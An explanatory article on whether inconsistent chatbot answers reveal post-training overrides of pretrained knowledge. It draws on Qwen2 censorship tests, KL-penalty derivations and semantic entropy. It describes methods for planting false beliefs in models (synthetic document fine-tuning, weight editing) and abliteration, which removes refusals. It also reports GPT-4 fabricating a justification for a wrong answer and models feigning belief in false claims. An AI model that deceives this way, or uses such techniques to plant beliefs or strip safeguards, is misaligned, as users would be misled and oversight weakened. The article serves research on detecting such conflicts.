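# Output inconsistency as a signal of conflict between pretrained knowledge and fine-tuning

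## Why one model gives different answers to the same question

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in two stages. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text from the web, books and computer code, and picks up a lot of information about the world. During post-training, its developers train it to behave in certain ways, such as answering questions, declining some requests, and sometimes giving particular answers on particular subjects. Those answers can conflict with what the model learned in pretraining. When they do, its answers may vary from one attempt to the next or contradict each other, and someone who can only chat with the model might be able to detect the conflict from that inconsistency alone.

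An early example comes from June 2024, when Leonard Lin, who trains Japanese-language models, informally tested Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. In *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct*, Lin (2024) reported that a question about Taiwan's political status produced the Chinese government's official position: "Taiwan has never been a country, but an inseparable part of China." The prompt "Tell me about Taiwan" instead produced a description of the island as "a self-governed entity since 1949". The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who publicized the test, remarked on how sensitive the model was to wording. Researchers have since studied newer censored models far more carefully.

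The model may well have learned the facts about Taiwan, been trained by Alibaba to give another answer, and still stated the facts when the question took a less familiar form. But two answers can't establish this, because language models give varying answers for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with censorship.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters until these probabilities fit real text. That text often amounts to 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026).

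Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents and is not yet very good at conversation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

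Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers show the model example questions with good answers and train it to reproduce the answers token by token. Reinforcement learning from human feedback often follows. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity that training tries to maximise is

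expected reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the model before this step, and β sets the price of moving. Newer recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code. All of these steps work by shifting probabilities that pretraining put in place.

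To produce an answer, the software normally samples: it draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, then at temperature T its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose that only two answers are possible, each a single token, and that at temperature 1 they have probabilities of 80% and 20%. With the model's parameters unchanged, lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 94% and 6%, and raising it to 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%.

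A response is one draw from a distribution, so a single response shows little about the rest of that distribution. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot playing the game never settles on a secret object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and when the player gives up, it names an object that fits them all. The paper predicts that regenerating this last reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well.

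It can take many samples to see a rare answer. An answer with a 2% probability has about an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples, and about an 87% chance in a hundred. Three identical replies are therefore only weak evidence that the model always gives the same answer.

A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes 1,000 runs of one Qwen3 model at temperature 0 on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman", which produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". They differed because rounding errors change with the number of requests a server is handling at once. The two birthplaces don't contradict each other, which is a good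 reason to count differences in meaning and ignore differences in wording when looking for conflicts of knowledge.

Outside testers cannot always choose a model's temperature. According to AWS's documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, users of that model, which Anthropic released in June 2026, can only set the temperature to 1.0 or leave it unset. A tester can still ask the same question a thousand times, but cannot lower the temperature to see which answer dominates or raise it to bring out the rare ones.

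### Three kinds of inconsistency

Resampling variance is how much a model's answers differ in meaning when a tester sends the same prompt many times. Lin asked Qwen2 what was happening to the Uyghurs in Xinjiang and published three replies. One defended the government's measures against terrorism and extremism, another focused on job programmes and schools but acknowledged "challenges and complexities", and the last refused to discuss politics. Yu found larger differences in *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, where two of the four Chinese chatbots tested occasionally gave opposite answers when Yu repeated a prompt in a new chat window.

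A model contradicts itself when it makes incompatible claims, whether within one response or across related questions. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-4. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685, and 9677 is prime.) In a separate session, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests at temperature 0, so random sampling is a poor explanation. They think the model answered "No" in its first word, before it could have worked anything out, and then produced a justification to match. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false supporting claims when asked about them separately. It had the relevant knowledge and contradicted it, even though nobody had trained it to deny that 9677 is prime.

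Prompt sensitivity occurs when a model changes its answer because of a difference in wording, format or language that should not matter. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner et al., 2021) counts a model as inconsistent if it completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC, whichever network is correct. After Qwen2 refused a set of questions in English, Lin asked it the same questions in Chinese and got over 80% fewer refusals.

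The Taiwan answers don't fit neatly into any one of these categories. Willison treated them as prompt sensitivity, but a request for a general description is not a paraphrase of a question about political status, and a model might reasonably stress different things in reply. However, the answers also conflict. The longer version of the official answer said that the People's Republic exercises sovereignty over the island, while the other answer said that the island governs itself. This is closer to self-contradiction across related questions, where the claim the model makes depends on the wording.

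### What counts as an override

An override is a case in which post-training makes a model favour an answer that differs from the one its pretrained knowledge supports. The base model gives answer A a higher probability than answer B, and post-training reverses that order. B can be a refusal, and A need not be true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which post-training made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. In those cases the override replaced a false answer with a true one, so even a perfect detector of overrides would flag some answers that are not lies.

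A model can also give inconsistent answers because it doesn't know the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The answers varied even though the model had no firm knowledge for any training to override. Such ignorance is not rare. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They argue that post-training does little to discourage such guessing, because most benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

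A model may also answer consistently without having learned a fact, because its training text contained something else in its place. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) uses the term "censorship bias" for the effect of learning from text that state censorship has already altered or reduced. A model trained on such text could repeat an official position it learned in pretraining, with no conflict between its pretrained knowledge and its fine-tuning.

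One of Lin's cases shows how hard it is to tell these apart. Lin asked Qwen2 about the "chained woman", a trafficking victim found chained in a hut in rural China in 2022. The model refused to answer in English, but in Chinese it gave the story of Liu Qiao'er, who resisted an arranged marriage in the 1930s. A model trained on little or no text about the case could have invented the same story, and the general subject of abuses in China might have triggered the English refusal. The answers are therefore not a clear example of altered or censored knowledge, although Claude, the chatbot Lin was using as a translator, called them one.

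The evidence on Taiwan is better. Yu points out that Chinese chatbots are likely to combine alignment training with keyword filters, which sit outside the model and cut off a conversation when a banned term appears. Lin ran Qwen2 on a local machine, so an outside filter is an unlikely cause. The second Taiwan answer also shows that the model had the information about self-government. Lin found that the Dolphin models, which other developers had fine-tuned from the Qwen2 base model, seemed largely or wholly free of the behaviour. This suggests that Alibaba's post-training was the source, but the Dolphin training might have removed a slant already present in the base model. Distinguishing between these explanations would require sampling the base model directly.

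### Three claims of rising strength

The idea that inconsistency gives away an override is really several ideas, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a model's inconsistency shows that post-training has overridden some of its pretrained knowledge. A high level of inconsistency is not enough to support this claim, because Elazar and colleagues found that models were already inconsistent after pretraining alone. BERT-large, a 2018 model from Google, gave matching answers to 61% of pairs of paraphrases. The figure was 65% for facts that it got right under at least one wording and 48% for the others, so ignorance adds to inconsistency even without post-training.

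Post-training can also make a model's answers more consistent. *Beyond Compression* (2026) gave models three rewordings of each mathematics problem and allowed 16 attempts at each rewording. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved all three rewordings for 26% of the problems, and the fully post-trained version did so for 84%. Supervised fine-tuning improved DSMath-7B's result, but the reinforcement learning that followed did not improve it further. In mathematics, though, pretraining and fine-tuning favor the same answer. For inconsistency to be a signal of conflict between them, it would have to be higher on questions where they favor different answers than on equally hard questions where they agree, and the base model would have to lack this excess.

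A stronger claim is that inconsistency shows which questions the override affects. Testing this requires a list of questions for which someone already knows whether training introduced an override, and the simplest way to know is to plant the overrides. The claim also requires a low rate of false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions involve an override, and a test flags 80% of those 50 but also 20% of the rest. It would flag 230 questions, of which only 40, about one in six, would involve an override. An auditor could still use such a list as a starting point, but it would omit overrides that produce consistent answers.

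The most ambitious claim is that the amount of inconsistency shows how far fine-tuning has changed the model. It relies on the view that post-training is a thin layer over intact knowledge. The paper *LIMA* (2023) proposed a version of this view, in which models acquire almost all their knowledge in pretraining and alignment mostly teaches them a format. Lambert accepts something like it for light post-training but thinks it fails for the most heavily trained models. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took about 5% as much computing time as the pretraining of its base model, and that share has been growing across the industry.

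Consistent answers are a problem for the depth claim because they can mean opposite things. In Yu's test, DeepSeek's chatbot consistently gave pro-government answers, while the answers of two rivals varied. Yu suggests that DeepSeek had either more thorough alignment training, which would mean the override is deep, or more one-sided training data, in which case there may be no override. To distinguish these explanations and define "deep" independently of inconsistency, researchers would need to train copies of one model on the same override with increasing force. They would then check whether each copy applies the new answer to related questions, keeps it when challenged and represents it internally like ordinary knowledge. They could test the last of these with a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as truth from the model's internal activations. The depth claim predicts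 that inconsistency should fall as these measures rise.

Even then, much would depend on which behaviour the researchers measured. Lin later edited Qwen2 using abliteration, which removes a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing. Refusals on the sensitive questions fell from nearly 100% to about 20%, which makes the censorship look shallow. But the English answers that replaced them mostly repeated the official line the model had been giving in Chinese, including the claim that the Uyghur internment camps are "a complete lie".

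## What theory predicts about overrides and inconsistent answers

How inconsistent an override makes a model's answers should depend on how strongly training pushed against what the model had already learned. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a short derivation gives an exact prediction. As the push gets stronger, inconsistency first rises and then falls, and the most thorough overrides produce answers as consistent as those based on ordinary knowledge.

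### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before training, π(y) its probability afterwards, and R(y) its reward. Written out, the objective with the KL penalty is to maximise

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π₀(y)]

and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the maximum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, the usual device for a constraint of this kind. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

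R(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Rearranging this and taking exponentials gives

π(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is the old one multiplied by an exponential of the reward, and a smaller β makes the reward count for more. The objective is strictly concave, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, so there is no other maximum. Physicists know the same form as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on language models largely rediscovered it for themselves.

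Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The model before fine-tuning is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the fine-tuned model is the posterior. On this reading, fine-tuning reweights the answers the model could already give. Any answer that had some probability before keeps some afterwards, so this kind of override is never total, though the surviving answers may be too rare for anyone to see.

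To apply this to an override, suppose the possible answers fall into two groups, the true ones and the ones training favours, and that all answers within a group earn the same reward. Let p₀ and p be the total probability of the true answers before and after training. Adding up the formula over each group and dividing one sum by the other cancels Z and leaves

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] − m, with m = (R_favoured − R_true) / β

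The log-odds of the true answer is ln[p / (1 − p)], which is zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Training subtracts a fixed amount m, the scaled margin, from the log-odds that pretraining produced. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, derive a related rule for rewards of 0 or 1, where training aims for at least one success in k attempts. The size of the shift then generally depends on how often the trained model succeeds. It is a fixed amount, as it is here, only when k is 1, and that amount is 1/β. The idea also works when rewards vary within each group. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, note that if every answer on one side earns at least Δ more than every answer on the other, the odds change by a factor of at least exp(Δ/β).

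The margin can be large even when the preference is slight. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 produces a margin of 10.

Answers that earn equal rewards, by contrast, keep their original proportions relative to each other. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows why by splitting the KL penalty into one part for the balance between good and bad answers and other parts for the proportions within each class. If all true answers earn the same reward, changing their relative proportions increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The true answers that survive an override should therefore resemble the true answers the model gave before, in both gist and detail. Anyone who can sample both models can check this.

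Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) make explicit in *Direct Preference Optimization* that π₀ is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, not the base model. Supervised fine-tuning may also have shifted the log-odds, but such shifts add up, so m can stand for the combined effect of all post-training.

### A worked example

Suppose the base model gives the true answer 95% of the time, so the odds are 19 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.94. Post-training then rewards the other answer.

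| Scaled margin m | Share of true answers | Variance p(1 − p) | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.048 | 1 |
| 1 | 87% | 0.109 | 2 |
| 2.94 | 50% | 0.250 | 5 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.101 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.0009 | about 3,500 |

The variance comes from scoring each answer 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't. It peaks at a margin of 2.94, where training exactly cancels what the model learned in pretraining, and is close to zero at a margin of 10. Above a margin of 5.89, twice the base log-odds, the trained model is more consistent than the base model. Consistent answers are therefore not evidence that there was no override.

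The amount of inconsistency also doesn't show how strong an override is. Margins of 1 and 5 give almost the same variance, although one model usually gives the true answer and the other usually doesn't. A tester who knows which answer is true can tell the two models apart by how often each gives it.

The last column follows from the chance of missing the true answer in n independent samples, which is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives

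n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

At a margin of 10, a thousand samples would have only a 58% chance of including a true answer. The formula also assumes that each sample comes from a fresh conversation. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly in one running text. The probabilities of the options drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled, because the model's earlier answers had become part of its input.

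Raising the temperature would help where the provider allows it. For single-token answers, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, so the 0.09% answer becomes a 2.9% answer and about 104 samples are enough. Longer answers are harder to interpret because the temperature acts on every token and the extra variety includes plain mistakes. With access to the model's raw scores, sampling is unnecessary for questions with single-token answers. Kim and colleagues computed the exact probability of each option directly.

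The example also implies that inconsistency can miss overrides. Suppose training applies a margin of 5 to every question on some political subject. A fact that the base model stated 60% of the time now appears in about 1% of answers, and one it stated 99.9% of the time still appears in 87%. Answers will be least consistent on a question that the base model got right about 99.3% of the time, because its log-odds of about 5 cancel the margin. All of these questions carry the same override, but inconsistency would reveal only those where training and pretraining are evenly matched.

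When the base model already leans towards the answer that training favours, more training always lowers the variance. Training also lowers the variance when the base model is evenly split. Rafailov and colleagues mention a misconception that half of all people believe, which developers want a model to know about but not to assert in half its answers. If the base model does split evenly, its variance is already at the maximum, and a margin of 3 in favour of the correct answer raises that answer's share to 95% and cuts the variance to 0.045. In this two-answer setting, then, only training against the base model's preference can raise the variance above its starting level.

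### Training that stops short of the optimum

Real training may never reach the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for this kind of training, as "one approximate optimizer" for the objective. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between specifying the wrong target distribution and specifying the right one but failing to reach it. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reviews work reporting that some common ways of implementing the KL penalty are biased. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance.

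Matrenok and colleagues note that some recent methods drop the penalty altogether. With β at zero, the objective does not depend on the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the resulting loss of variety to the objective itself, rather than to the usual explanations of weak regularisation or too little exploration. Supervised fine-tuning leads to a similar result, since its loss is lowest when the model gives the target answer with certainty. In either case, if the model still gives some true answers, it is because training stopped early or did not fully succeed.

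The arithmetic in the worked example still holds, because it depends only on the total shift in log-odds. But a partial override, such as a margin of 2.94, could be either the intended result of a mild preference or an intermediate point in training that would eventually produce a complete override.

Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposing cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The training always favoured one side. Within a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the models were choosing that side on nearly all held-out questions, including those about work and family, which the training had left out. This happened even when a model had initially leaned the other way. The result fits the prediction that sustained one-sided training eventually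 makes a model's answers consistent, although these questions have no true answer, so the models were not suppressing a fact.

The derivation cannot explain the spread to new areas, because it treats each prompt separately and lets the probabilities take any values. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so the size of the margin on a question not included in training depends on how the network generalises.

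### Counting meanings and splitting the variance

Real answers don't arrive sorted into two groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) handles this with semantic entropy, which it computes in three steps: sample several answers to a prompt, group those with the same meaning, and take the entropy of the groups,

H = −Σ p_g ln p_g

where p_g is the total probability of the answers in group g. A tester who sees only text can use each group's share of the samples.

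Suppose a model answers a question about Taiwan ten times. Four replies call it part of China, three say it belongs to China, two say it governs itself and one says it has its own government. The entropy over the four wordings is 1.28. Grouping the replies by meaning gives shares of 70% and 30% and a semantic entropy of 0.61. With two groups, semantic entropy can be at most ln 2, or 0.69, and it rises and falls with the variance p(1 − p), where p is the share of replies in one group.

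Very high semantic entropy is a better sign of ignorance than of an override, unless training has encouraged many different evasions. If one firmly learned answer competes with one trained answer, there are only two groups, so the entropy can't exceed 0.69. A model that has no idea of somebody's birthday and chooses evenly among 365 dates would have an entropy of 5.9.

The method groups two answers together only if each implies the other. Being born in Queens implies being born in New York City, but the reverse doesn't hold, so the eight odd replies about Feynman's birthplace would form a separate group. Semantic entropy therefore reflects differences in detail as well as contradictions, and someone still has to read the groups to distinguish the two.

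It also covers only one prompt at a time. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), which reports better results from a refined version, divides a model's total uncertainty into two parts that add up. Semantic entropy measures the part that comes from the randomness of a given model's answers, and the other part reflects doubt about which model is right. For overrides, the more useful division is between repeated sampling and rewording. If p_w is the share of true answers under wording w, and p̄ is the average share over all wordings, then

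p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first term on the right is variation within a prompt, and the second is variation between wordings. Two models that give true answers half the time can split this total of 0.25 differently. If a model gives 50% true answers under each of two wordings, all its variation is within prompts. If it always gives true answers under one wording and never under the other, all its variation is between wordings, and repeating either prompt would not reveal it.

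An override that fails to generalise would behave much like the second model. Suppose training applies a margin of 10 to the familiar form of a question and has no effect on an unusual form. The model would then give the true answer 0.09% of the time on the familiar form and 95% of the time on the unusual one, and about 90% of the total variance would lie between the two wordings. A tester would need about 3,500 repetitions of the familiar question to have a good chance of seeing a true answer, but only one or two tries at the unusual one. In theory, then, a tester who can ask a limited number of questions should use most of them to try new wordings.

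Shares estimated from a few samples differ by chance even if the wording makes no difference. With ten samples per wording and a true share of 50%, chance alone gives the estimated shares a variance of 0.025. Testers need to subtract this variance from the observed variance before they attribute any variation to wording.

### A mixture of characters

This arithmetic concerns only the probabilities of answers. It doesn't show that the model believes the 95% answer and that training taught it to say something else. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* argues against that interpretation. On its account, a model produces text in the voice of many possible characters, with a probability distribution over them that narrows as a conversation goes on. These characters can hold beliefs in the sense that a character in a play does, but the underlying model has no beliefs and no "true authentic voice"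 for training to suppress.

In symbols, the probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(y | c, x)

where c runs over the characters that might be speaking. A base model's 95% would then mean that the speakers it imitates in such a context usually give that answer. Reward would work by favouring some speakers over others. A character that always gives the rewarded answer gains, relative to one that always gives the true answer, by a factor of exp(m). This is exactly the shift in the worked example, so repeating one prompt cannot decide between a model with a suppressed belief and a model with a different cast.

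The paper proposes a behavioural test to distinguish three kinds of falsehood. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary widely when a tester regenerates them. They will vary little if the model is playing an honest character with wrong information. In the paper's example, a model whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France, the 2018 winner, as champion. A deceptive character's answers may also be steady in any one setting, but the character has to adapt to what each listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer might lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester can expose the deception by playing both buyers.

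The first half of this test misclassifies overrides. An override with a margin of 2.94 produces widely varying answers and would look like making things up, while one with a margin of 10 would look like an honest mistake. The second half works better, because changing the setting is also the best way to find an override that depends on wording. The paper is mainly about base models, and it leaves open how well its account applies after reinforcement learning, which might blur the line between the model and the characters it plays. This is a large gap, because overrides are by definition a product of post-training.

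### What it takes to attribute a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, are more open to the idea that models have beliefs. They argue that keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict text, so sceptics who say a model merely predicts text are confusing its goal with its means. But they doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone. Psychologists and economists can pay people for accurate forecasts or watch how they bet, but a language model has no use for the money. Herrmann and Levinstein also object that models do little except emit text. This objection is somewhat weaker now that models work as agents, though the problem of motive remains. They would look inside the model for a representation of truth, and they set out four requirements for it, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

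Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right about settled facts that the model should have learned. This is too weak on its own, because other properties coincide with truth on such facts, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. These properties diverge from truth on the political questions where overrides are likely. High accuracy can also be misleading. In earlier work by the two authors, probes that scored over 80% on common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

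Coherence requires the representation to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is rephrased. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also represent "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. This requirement applies to the internal representation, so a model could meet it even if its stated answers change with every rewording. Uniformity requires the same representation across subjects, so that a method that works on cities also works on history. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge some weak evidence against uniformity in existing models.

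Finally, the model has to use the representation to produce its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and checking whether the answers change to match. This requirement matters most for overrides and is the hardest to check. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs would help a model deceive just as much as they would help it tell the truth, so output depends on more than belief. In the fullest sense of an override, the representation of truth would stay the same and only its link to the answer would change. Inconsistent answers could come from such an override, but they could equally come from a model with no representation of truth.

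### Telling an override from ignorance or a mixture

If the base model is available, the simplest and most useful test is to ask it the same question. If training has overridden its knowledge, the base model should clearly favour one answer and the trained model should favour it less. If the problem is ignorance, the base model's answers should be scattered too. With both models' probabilities, there is no need to infer anything from inconsistency, because the margin is the difference between their log-odds. Rafailov and colleagues use the same relation in reverse to calculate the reward that a trained model implies.

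Even without access to the base model, the pattern of disagreement still helps distinguish guessing from a partial override. Guesses tend to differ from each other, like the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai. True answers that remain after an override should agree across samples and wordings, and should include correct details that a guess would be unlikely to get right. Yes-or-no questions are poorly suited to this test because guesses can only split between two answers, which looks the same as a partial override.

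To tell an override from a mixture of characters, a tester has to fix who is speaking, for example by telling both the base model and the trained model to continue an encyclopedia article or to answer as a foreign ministry spokesman. The two models should then answer alike if training only changed how likely each character is, but they should still differ if it changed what the characters say. Comparing the trained model with itself under different instructions isn't enough, because base models also answer differently in different voices.

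Dierking and colleagues ran something close to this test when they told their models which side of a value to take. The models followed instructions to take either side well at first, but less well as training continued, and eventually picked the favoured option whatever the instruction. Training seems to have changed how the characters answer, not just which characters the model plays. However, some versions that no longer chose the opposing option from a list could still argue for it in their own words.

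They also asked whether the models refused to follow the instruction or could no longer tell which answer it called for, and found that it was mostly the latter. Yet a little extra training on recognising the two sides raised both recognition and instruction-following from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained default. Either the models had kept the ability but could not use it, or they relearned it very quickly. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition questions resembled the instructions, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

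An override is hardest to detect when it holds under every wording and in every voice. A model that gave the true answer 95% of the time before fine-tuning with a margin of 10 would then give it about 0.09% of the time, and a model that learned from censored text might give it at that rate from the start. If the two match on every prompt, no number of samples will distinguish them, and a tester would need the base model or a way to read the internal state.

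## Experiments that plant a conflict on purpose

Nobody outside Alibaba knows for certain which of Qwen2's answers post-training changed. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the conflict themselves. They train a model to accept a false claim, or to forget something it learned, and then look for signs of the original answer. Because they know what they overrode, they can tell a real detection from a false alarm.

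### Making a model believe something false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta, normally one claim per copy. To test whether the model believed a claim or just repeated it, they defined a measure called belief depth. A model believes a claim deeply if it applies the claim in related tasks, keeps to it under scrutiny and challenge, and represents it internally much as it represents knowledge from pretraining.

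The claims differed in how badly they clashed with what the model already knew.

| Class | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of one event |
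| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

Claims about events after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, make a useful comparison because the model has no pretrained answer for fine-tuning to override.

Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of planting the claims. The simplest was prompting. Claude wrote 20 system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation), and the researchers kept the one that worked best. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so it is not an override, but it shows how a model behaves when it merely goes along with a claim.

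They also tried editing the model's weights directly with AlphaEdit, which treats part of the network as a lookup table linking subjects to objects. For example, it can change the entry for the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

The most successful method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and academic papers that treat the claim as true, and the target model learns to predict them token by token, as in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, plus 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents all drew on one detailed account of a world where the claim was true, including explanations and consequences.

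The researchers tested whether a model applied a claim by giving it tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. A model that had learned the false baking temperature had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response was consistent with the false claim or with the facts. Prompted models and document-trained models both applied most of the claims widely. Edited models did badly, often applying one consequence of a claim but missing the others. Someone who asked an edited model several related questions would therefore have a good chance of finding a contradiction in its answers.

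The document-trained models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although the documents were all in English, so changing the language didn't reveal the conflict. Qwen2, by contrast, refused far fewer of Lin's questions in Chinese than in English.

### Two laws of gravity

The methods produced different results when the researchers challenged the models. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Prompted models gave up many of their claims, while document-trained models became only slightly less likely to give the false answer. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns of conversation and pointed out contradictions. The document-trained models mostly kept to their claims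 and often argued back with details from the invented world.

Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, which reasons in text before answering, and had it write up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. None of their methods for lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced the model's belief in the planted claims. The model switched positions partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one transcript, it wrote that 350°F is the usual advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

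Egregious claims were the main exception. After training on documents about inverse-cube gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. Under this law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth, rather than to a quarter as under the real inverse-square law. But when the researchers showed the model a text that stated the false law and asked what was wrong with the text, the model could identify the error.

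This is close to the pattern that a method for detecting overrides would be designed to find. The model still had the correct physics, and one kind of request brought it out while another did not. Repeating the physics problem might never have shown this, since the disagreement was between tasks. The results for plausible claims are some evidence that a request to find errors doesn't simply push a model to call something false whether or not it has a reason to. Document-trained models given the same kind of request typically failed to spot the falsehoods in texts about those claims.

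Those plausible claims are also the biggest problem for the method. The models used them in their work, defended them in debate and overlooked them when looking for mistakes. A tester would have seen consistent answers and had no reason to suspect an override, although there often was one.

The pattern broadly fits the prediction that answers are least consistent where training roughly cancels what a model already knew. Slocum and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to measure how probable each false claim seemed to the model before training. This predicted how well training would instil the claim, with an r² of about 0.6 on most tests. Belief usually emerged somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents, and adding more documents helped most with egregious claims. For one egregious claim, the model gave the false answer to 80% of open-ended questions after training on 40,000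 different documents, but to only 50% after the same number of training steps on 2,000 repeated documents. The model trained on fewer documents would therefore look less consistent.

Showing a model contrary evidence is a poor test for an override. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the real facts, the document-trained models became much less likely to repeat their false claims. A search that returned the false account similarly shifted the original model's answers toward that account, although it had no planted belief. In both cases the models were following the text they had just read, so the first result does not show that buried knowledge came back.

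The researchers also tested whether document-trained models were only pretending. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, and it did so convincingly until they asked it to scrutinise its answers or put it in a situation where a wrong answer would do real harm. Under the same tests, document-trained models still kept to their subtle claims and their claims about past events. In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on conversations whose instructions called the claim false and told the model to pretend otherwise. Without those instructions, the trained models no longer gave the false answers. Training can evidently teach a model to play a part without changing what it says when it isn't playing one, as we would expect from the account of a model as a mixture of characters.

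### What the probes could and couldn't separate

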